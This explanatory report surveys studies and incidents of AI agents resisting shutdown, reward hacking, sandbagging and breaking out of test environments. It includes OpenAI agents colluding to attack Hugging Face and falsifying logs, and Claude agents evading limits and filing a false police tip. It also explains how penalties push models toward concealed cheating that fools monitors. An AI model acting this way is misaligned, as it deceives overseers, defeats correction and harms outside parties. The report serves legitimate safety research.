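These tests measure only how an agent responds after a request arrives. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score.

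### Leaving the decision to the agent

Failures are far more common when the agent has to carry out the decision itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, placed 15 models in simulated jobs where a person handed them a decision about their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. They counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome as self-preservation, whatever its motive. Self-preservation occurred in 26.4 percent of 6,944 episodes, with rates ranging from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

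Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to stop in only about 1 percent of Biyani and colleagues' command-line tests with verification. The two figures are compatible because *SurvAIval* deliberately combines pressures such as permanent deletion and a lack of review, and it counts protests and delays as well as refusals. But a low failure rate on one shutdown test is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

The *SurvAIval* results also complicate the dispute about motives, because neither concern for their own survival nor unfinished work and unclear instructions can account for all of the agents' behavior. The agent resisted and cited its own fate in 10 percent of episodes when it faced deletion and in 3 percent when it faced restriction, but it resisted and cited its task in 12 percent of episodes in both cases. In another comparison, agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24 percent of episodes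 when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5 percent when the score had no such consequence. However, agents asked to uninstall themselves resisted in 10 percent of episodes, but in 54 percent when this would also destroy a clinic's only copy of its notes.

All of these episodes were simulated, with another model playing the person. *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports a milder case from OpenAI's internal use. A model working as a research assistant read that a system update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart, dropped the idea, left handover notes and warned the researcher. Orseau and Armstrong had set aside this kind of scheduled interruption, because people want the agent to prepare for it rather than act as if it will never happen. The difficulty is getting the agent to prepare in useful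 ways, such as writing handover notes, without preparing in ways that defeat the shutdown.

In the self-preservation cases in *SurvAIval*, agents prevented the step people wanted 82 percent of the time when they had to take it themselves, often by agreeing and then doing nothing. When the step was already scheduled and would happen unless they interfered, they prevented it less than half the time. Industrial interlocks already work like the scheduled step, shutting equipment down without the controller's cooperation. Because agents sometimes canceled the scheduled step, Zhang and colleagues recommend logging such interventions and making them reversible.

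## Training language models to act on computer systems

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to train it on tasks such as repairing a faulty program. The reward often comes from an automatic check of the result, and models have repeatedly learned to pass such checks without doing the work. Many can explain, when asked, that the user didn't want this, so ignorance of the goal doesn't explain the cheating.

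### From text to commands

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes a coding agent as a language model plus a *harness*, the ordinary software around it. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools. If the model's reply contains a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the record of the conversation and sends the whole record back to the model. This repeats until a reply contains no command.

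When the task is treated as a Markov decision process, the state is the text so far, including the results of earlier commands, and an action is the model's next output. According to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), the model typically receives a reward only when it finishes, and developers often set the discount factor to 1 because there are no earlier rewards. The text doesn't fully describe the computer. For example, a file that the model hasn't opened may determine whether its next command works, so the model often has to inspect the computer before it acts.

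One source of reward is human judgement. People rate a language model's answers, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict the ratings. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes using the reward model as the environment for training the language model. Errors in the reward model can spread to later language models. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. A reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures, and OpenAI used outputs from the resulting models to train new ones.

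The other main source of reward is an automatic check. Gui explains how developers build one for programming. They take a bug already fixed in a public project, restore the code to its state before the fix, and give the agent a description of the bug. Hidden tests, which fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, determine the reward. Nobody has to read the agent's work, so developers can run very many attempts.

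Tests measure only part of what people want from a program, so an agent's code can pass them and still fail human review, even if the agent doesn't cheat. *Progress Report* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes running an agent on a small set of real software tasks. The code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review.

### Policy gradients and group-relative advantages

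A policy-gradient method adjusts the network's weights so that actions from successful attempts become more likely. The basic formula is

∇J = average over attempts of A × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here J is the expected return, and ∇J is the direction of weight change that raises J fastest. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes the action at step t more likely. The *advantage*, A, measures how much better the attempt went than expected. Training makes the attempt's actions more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

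Someone has to decide what "expected" means. Actor-critic methods train a second network to estimate it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) credits to Shao and colleagues (2024), avoids the second network by running the same task several times and comparing the results:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

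Suppose four attempts at a repair score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. A common variant instead subtracts the average of the other three scores from each score, which gives each pass an advantage of 2/3 and each failure −2/3.

Suppose the first attempt repaired the program and the fourth changed the test so that it always passes. Both have an advantage of +1, and nothing in the formula distinguishes them, so training reinforces the tampering as much as the repair.

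The effect on the policy can be worked out in a simplified case where the agent makes a single choice, tampering with probability 0.1 and attempting a repair with probability 0.9. Let θ be the log-odds of tampering. An attempt that tampers changes θ by 0.9 times its advantage, and an honest attempt changes it by −0.1 times its advantage. The average over the four attempts is

(0.9 − 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.25

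With a step size of 1, this update raises the probability of tampering from 10 percent to about 12.5 percent. The two honest failures contribute to the rise because each makes honest repair less likely. On average, the probability keeps rising as long as tampering passes more often than honest repair.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is about 2.65, while each of the seven failures has −0.38. A hack that happens to succeed on a task the model can hardly ever solve is therefore reinforced much more strongly than a hack on an easy task. If all the attempts pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. Gui therefore looked for tasks with widely varying scores, which lie at the edge of what models can do, and found that attempts to cheat were concentrated on the hardest ones, so the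 tasks most useful for training are also likely to lead to the most cheating.

The method also assigns credit very coarsely, applying one number to the whole attempt, whereas Q-learning moved the cost of a late pump run back one step at a time. If an agent issues 200 commands, one of which alters the test, and the attempt passes, training reinforces all 200 commands and any written reasoning that led to the alteration.

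### Why plant engineers' safeguards don't transfer

BCOOLER chose twelve values for one kind of plant, and its engineers could protect that plant with 83 limits. Nobody can list a coding agent's actions in advance, because it can write any program. Blocking one action may leave others that have the same effect. Rogero reports that when the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried other commands to get around the block.

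Harnesses impose limits, such as asking the user before the agent runs a command that isn't on an approved list. Limits on the environment are usually firmer, because they don't depend on recognising a bad command. For example, an agent on a computer without a network connection can't download an answer, whatever command it runs.

A coding agent also starts with knowledge that a plant controller lacks. The car that stopped on the highway ramp learned the benefit of stopping by trial and error. A language model was trained on text about software tests and how programmers store old versions of code, so it may find a loophole on its first attempt. Dharna and colleagues argue that models with such broad training can make the older failures of reinforcement learning worse. The same knowledge also lets people tell the model what they want in ordinary language instead of putting everything into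 the reward.

Training language models also requires developers to get many more rewards right. Zhan and colleagues could study one reward formula for two server rooms, but even the fairly small experiment in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* has 1,461 programming tasks in its training set. The experiment rewarded models using a deliberately leaky check and kept a strict one for auditing, so hacking shows up as a gap between the two pass rates. A commercial developer who had a strict check for every task would presumably use it as the reward.

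### METR's tests in 2025

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports on tests of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, and the scoring software compared the program's output with a correct answer. o3's program searched the scoring software's memory for that answer and returned it. It also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so it seemed to run almost instantly.

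The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the tasks. METR found it in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, which implies a rate of at least 30 percent. On one of those problems, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests this is because agents could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the models to try, though the tasks were also harder. METR's detection was crude, so the true rates may be higher.

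METR then asked o3 whether its plan to take the stored answer followed the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its actions were fine. METR also added instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times:

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| none | 80% |
| use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
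| do not cheat | 80% |
| do not reward hack | 70% |
| take no shortcuts, because the result will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The gap between 80 and 70 percent is two runs out of 20, so none of these instructions clearly helped. People attempting the same tasks had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knew of only one comparable case among them.

The models received no reward for their scores in these tests. METR takes the behaviour as evidence of what the models learned in training, where environments were presumably similar. That is plausible, but testing finished models can't confirm it.

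### Evidence that training is responsible

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compares two models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3 learned its later skills mainly by imitating examples, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned them by reinforcement learning. On tasks with a shortcut, V3 exploited it in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent. If each of the benchmark's 180 tasks per model counts once, that is 1 case against 25. As Thaman acknowledges, the models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

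All of the benchmark's tasks could be solved without cheating. One task asked the agent to find certain entries in a large log, which took about eight steps. An o3 agent instead found a file of answers that belonged to the grading software and copied the answers in two steps. Across 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for R1-Zero. Models with rates near zero used exploits more often on harder versions of the tasks, so a low rate on ordinary tasks may not hold on harder ones.

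Gui tested whether models would look for existing answers even when none were available. Nine coding models worked on 20 hard problems from three large software projects, three times each. Gui had removed later versions of the code, cut off the network and limited the agents to reading files. Nearly every model still searched for the official fix, first in the project's history, then in its low-level storage, and sometimes across the whole disk.

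Gui calls this a shortcut that models learned in badly prepared training environments. The experiment included no training, so it doesn't test that explanation. Some of the searches may also have been legitimate. Gui puts queries about installed packages in the most serious category, but one of the 20 tasks was to repair a package's dependencies.

### Cheating by newer models

The 2026 cases that Rogero collects involve more steps. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack in about 80 percent of runs on an early version of a METR test called MirrorCode. In a test of web research, it sometimes identified the benchmark and tried to decode the answer key, succeeding twice and failing 16 times. Cursor, a maker of programming software, had another model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark. That model judged that in 63 percent of the successful runs, Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known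 solution instead of working one out.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR did not consider Sol's results a robust measure of its abilities. When an agent cheats this often, people lose the measurements they would use to decide how much to trust it.

System cards, the reports companies publish with new models, contain similar findings. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises several from Anthropic. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In about 5 percent of sampled training runs for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity found signs that the model was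 aware of a grader, even where neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

More capable models don't always cheat more. Cursor found that they generally did, except among GPT models. The ImpossibleBench benchmark showed the same pattern, except among Claude models, but on SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. The newest models may be improving. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

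### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of how learning to reward hack affects a model's other behaviour, using coding environments of the kind in its production training. According to Rogero's summary, learning to reward hack drastically increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the problem from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Thaman is more cautious, writing that the wider effects appeared in some evaluations.

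A language model uses the same weights for everything it does, and the Anthropic result suggests that rewarding a model for cheating on one task can change how it behaves on others, including in situations where no reward was offered. By contrast, a chemical plant's agent that exploited a faulty sensor would not be expected to start exploiting other equipment, because its policy covers only one process.

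Reward hacking may spread partly as a way of reasoning. Thaman found that 72 percent of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. One R1-Zero agent invented the results of an analysis and described this as prioritising a valid submission under time pressure. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training can favour such reasoning even when the reward never evaluates it. Under the policy-gradient formula, a pass reinforces the excuse along with the action. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic named motivated reasoning as one of two alignment problems behind its models' unauthorised actions on real systems in 2026.

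### Closing loopholes and clarifying instructions

Removing opportunities for exploits has the best-measured effect. Thaman made the environments harder to exploit, for instance by removing the folder that held the grader's answers. Exploit rates fell by 5.7 percentage points, from about 6.5 percent to about 0.8 percent, a relative reduction of 87.7 percent. The models completed as many tasks as before. However, somebody has to think of each loophole to remove it, and a more capable model may find others.

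Better instructions can also prevent cheating in some circumstances. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents faced a test that contradicted the written specification. Five of seven models cheated, in 88 percent of the relevant episodes. After the researchers added one sentence stating whether the test or the specification had priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict.

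METR's instructions had almost no effect, but the two studies tested different things. The added sentence resolved a real conflict between two instructions, much as clearer wording reduced resistance to shutdown. Telling o3 not to cheat gave it no new information, since it already recognised that the plan went against the user's wishes. The later study also used newer models. Clear instructions take little effort and are worth giving, but they can't be relied on when a model understands the user's intention and disregards it.

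### Penalising cheats that a monitor catches

Developers can have a second model look for cheating and reduce the reward when it finds any. This discourages cheating in general, but it also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, gives a simple model of the trade-off. The pay-offs are

open cheating: v(1 − p d₀) − k

concealed cheating: v(1 − p d₁) − c − k

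where v is the reward for a cheat that goes unpunished, p is the chance that a detected cheat loses its reward, d₀ and d₁ are the chances of detection, k is the effort of cheating and c is the extra effort of hiding it. Suppose d₀ is 0.9, d₁ is 0.2, c is 0.1 and k is 0.05, and honest work on a solvable task earns 1 minus an effort of 0.2:

| | No penalty | Detected cheats lose the reward | Cheating earns nothing |
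|---|---|---|---|
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.85 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| Honest work, solvable task | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Giving up, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty makes honest work the best choice on the solvable task. On the unsolvable one, it replaces open cheating with concealed cheating, which is worse for anyone who relies on detecting cheating. If honest work took an effort of 0.4, concealed cheating would be the best choice on the solvable task too. Making cheating worthless, as in the last column, avoids this. METR similarly recommends using the monitor to find exploits and then repairing the scoring function instead of punishing the model.

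Hochberg also considers rewarding the model for an honest report. In this example, the reward on an unsolvable task would have to exceed 0.65 to make honesty a better choice than concealed cheating. But with a reward that high, a model that finds the work hard enough would do better to report failure on tasks it could have solved.

METR and Rogero both cite OpenAI research in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to hide their intentions and continued to hack. Monitoring that reasoning without using it in the reward is safer. In a pilot, OpenAI ran METR's automatic classifier on 2,752 past queries to o3, and a manual check of the flagged reasoning confirmed that the model had been planning to hack. Such monitoring works only when models write down what they are doing, and the finding about Opus 4.8's internal activity shows that they don't always do so.

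### Changing what the model learns from a hack

*Inoculation prompting* leaves the loophole in place but tells the model during training that exploiting it is acceptable. Because this permission is part of the state, a rewarded hack teaches the model to hack when it has permission, which it does not have in ordinary use. Rogero describes the method as better than feedback training at preventing the wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's study. Anthropic recommends it as one layer of defence among several, and Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which models still generalised in undesirable ways.

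Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, try to confine hacking to a designated set of parameters. When a monitor detects a hack, training changes only those parameters, which the developers delete afterwards. In their experiments, this prevented hacks and still taught the model the intended task. It also prevented hacks that the monitor could not detect, perhaps because these had come to depend on the same parameters. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors, so the method's value for a large commercial model is unknown.

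### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner, one of the researchers behind that method, had argued in 2022 that reward shapes an agent's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal. In the policy-gradient formula, reward only determines how strongly an update changes the weights. Training strengthens whatever processes led to the rewarded action. The network receives and produces text, and it need not contain any representation of reward. Engineers often say that an agent "wants" or "maximises" reward, which Turner considered a misunderstanding of what reward does.

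In a well-known experiment consistent with this view, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there, so it was not seeking the coin, let alone the reward. On Turner's account, an agent that has never tampered with its reward will not start just because tampering would increase that reward, since training can reinforce only what the agent has already done.

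Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, accept that a model can earn high reward without any notion of reward, but argue that this becomes less likely as training expands. A narrow habit such as "run right" works in one game, while finding out what the grader checks and satisfying it works in almost every environment, so varied training favours the broader strategy. Language models can form this strategy because they have a concept of a grader. Ordinary correction may not remove it, because a model that predicts the grader correctly behaves just like one whose goal is to help.

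To separate the two, the team changed models' beliefs about the grader by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete the task. The models came from an early and a late stage of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

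| Stage of training | Broke promise: grader wants completion | Broke promise: grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. When the choice was between harmless programming styles, models in training increasingly followed the grader's supposed taste over that of users or leadership. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. In a separate comparison, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15.

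The increase during training is stronger evidence than the size of any single gap. When the team checked the method on a model they had trained to please users, the model slightly favored the grader in three of four tests. The team attributes this to imperfect training, but the result suggests that absolute levels should be interpreted cautiously. Most of the tests involved coding, and the o3 models lacked the safety training that a released version receives.

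These results count against a strong reading of Turner's argument, in which trained models would rarely pay attention to reward. They don't contradict the mechanism he described, because reasoning about the grader earns reward and training can reinforce it like any other behaviour. They also don't establish that reward is the model's ultimate goal, since Højmark and colleagues' definition includes models that satisfy graders for other reasons, such as avoiding modification. Inoculation prompting offers some support for Turner's emphasis, because permission to hack affects what a model learns even though hacking can earn reward with or without it.

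People who supervise an agent need to know what it will do when it believes that nobody is grading it, or that the grader wants something the supervisors don't. The late o3 model kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed that honesty scored well, and an ordinary honesty test might have recorded that as good character.

### Paul Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *Sock puppets*). By takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview the same month, he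 put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 percent than 1 percent (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

The lectures connected this risk to the way companies train models. Training rewards high scores, which are not the same as helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) also reports Christiano's point that models can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. Baum similarly concludes that if training rewards undetected violations, more training can make a model better at evading its monitor, and that a better monitor does not end the contest between them.

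The evidence on reward hacking supports the first part of Christiano's argument well. Models exploit their graders, some recognize that they are doing so, and in one major training run they became more sensitive to the grader. This evidence isn't enough to estimate the probability of takeover, which also depends on how quickly capabilities grow, whether models that game tests go on to seek power, and whether people respond in time. The experiments measured none of these. METR described the cheating it saw in 2025 as relatively benign because it was easy to spot.

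Falling rates of detected cheating could mean that a model has stopped cheating, or that it has become better at recognising when someone is checking. Christiano expects repairing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

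## Incidents in which agents acted on systems outside their task

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents did this without being told to, in order to cheat on their tests, whereas earlier models had mostly cheated inside the tests themselves.

An incident like this can have several causes at once, and each needs a different repair. A reward or score may favour the wrong behaviour, an instruction may be ambiguous, the agent may have more access than its task needs, or people may notice too late to stop it.

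### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a weakness in a piece of software, and the agent must use it to retrieve a secret string called the *flag*. The main independent source on what happened is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint effort with the AI safety group Redwood Research. It found that the instructions clearly stated that an agent could use only the named weakness and would fail if it got the flag any other way.

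From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each on its own isolated computer without a direct internet connection. They could install software from a shared internal server. About 95 percent of the agents in the later attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most its models could do.

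ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks can't be done because the target program can't be exploited through the named weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

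### From a shared server to another company

Agents that were stuck searched the shared server for anything useful and noticed traces of other agents. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had not authorised any of this. One agent with a large computing budget became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments.

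On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The attack grew quickly the next day. METR found that, of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90 percent joined. About 700 agents took part in all. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

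The two companies' accounts and METR's give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | one left a note for others on the shared server during training | |
| Late May | others reached the internet through the server | an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access |
| 26–27 June | took administrator control of the server | responders traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
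| 4–7 July | overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, which also erased the messages, and resumed testing |
| 8 July | started a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI began to investigate an alert |
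| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and announced it |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. The company then used AI to reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

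### Why the agents attacked

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. METR gave a different explanation. Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also examine the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the named weakness. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could get past this check.

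OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

The best evidence about motive comes from the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
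| shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| helping other agents | 21 |

In the analysis, the main reason was understanding the scorer for about 60 percent of agents and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent. METR cautions that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, so OpenAI's July description was more incomplete than wrong.

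The agents knew that they had left their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway. A few refused. In its search, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain false entries. The false entries METR found were small tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

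Some agents risked or gave up their own tasks so that others could learn about the scoring, so an interest in their own scores does not explain everything the agents did. In several cases, they had already decided that they had almost no chance of succeeding, so they gave up little by helping. An OpenAI researcher also pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some settings.

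### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded the first message boards, which appeared during training in May, and the takeover of OpenAI's cluster on 19 July. Nearly all the records date from 7 July or later.

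OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. METR states that, except where noted, the redactions were not important to its conclusions. It also admits that it worried a serious investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry affected some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

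Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, far more than the three investigators could read in the time they had. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, although Sol was one of the two models under investigation. Sol made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. METR could not rule out that Sol had misled them deliberately.

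The investigators did not have time to check Sol's classification of motives carefully. Even with many mistakes, a count of 97 out of 100 would still show a large majority, but the split between 60 and 30 percent might change. The sample consists of agents that joined at the peak, so it is better evidence about followers than about the few that started the attack.

### Which causes the evidence supports

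Late detection has the strongest support. OpenAI staff saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, responders linked the same kind of activity to ExploitGym and let the test continue. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response. It already had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. Earlier detection would have limited the damage, but would not have changed what the agents were inclined to do.

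Excessive access also contributed. Agents that were supposed to be isolated shared a server that could reach the internet. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws, rather than through a route OpenAI had simply left open.

The tests also lacked the safeguards used in OpenAI's commercial products. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions its customers get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This result is preliminary and does not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software, but it suggests that training alone did not determine how the models behaved.

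The original instruction was unambiguous, and the agents discussed its limits at length, but messages from other agents later caused confusion. One agent hesitated because nobody had authorised it to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. The agents in the test also had no good alternative to continuing with an impossible task. OpenAI now plans to reward models for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely.

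The role of reward is harder to establish. The scorer was flawed because it accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it. But the agents believed it didn't, so this flaw can't have led them to Hugging Face. The reward they received earlier, in training, is a more plausible cause.

After the incident, OpenAI searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents' attempts to probe the environment beyond permitted limits had become more common as the run went on. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp through an interface that did not allow this. It took control of the computer it was working on, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI's technical report also says that unauthorised data sharing between agents rose sharply during the same run, and that training reinforced it.

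OpenAI says only that this reinforcement "may have contributed" to the attack. That caution is right, because the model was also becoming more skilled during training, and greater skill alone might have helped it find more ways around its limits. A direct test would be to retrain the model without the rewarded violations and see whether the behaviour disappeared. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to have enough access to trace misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs, and thinks experiments that remove parts of the training data would help. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the link to reinforcement learning is a reasonable inference that nobody has yet demonstrated.

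### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

In a technical report published in August, OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. OpenAI also says that it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws.

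The warnings of May and June support California's position on this point. By 27 June, responders knew that agents in this test were exchanging messages and using the shared server to reach other parts of the network. Foreseeing an attack on an outside company required a further inference. Agents had used strangers' exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI has found no evidence that those cases were connected to the July attack.

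### Four other incidents

The Hugging Face attack is unusually well documented. For other incidents of 2025 and 2026, the public evidence is thinner and supports fewer conclusions about cause:

| Incident | Flawed reward or score | Ambiguous instruction | Excessive access | Late detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | not shown | not shown | probable | government told about three months later |
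| Real websites (Anthropic) | inferred | unlikely in most cases | yes | yes, in one case |
| Weakened monitoring (OpenAI) | inferred | yes, in part | yes | not shown |
| Cloud interruption (Amazon) | not shown | not shown | yes, by Amazon's account | not shown |

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September, a delay that is well established. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". The breach's similarity to the Hugging Face case is not evidence that the training OpenAI suspects in that case also caused this one.

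Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

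Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and judged the real-world effects minimal. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, so a misunderstanding of the task is unlikely to explain its actions.

Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form to send a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched a description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department, in Philadelphia, treated the message as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

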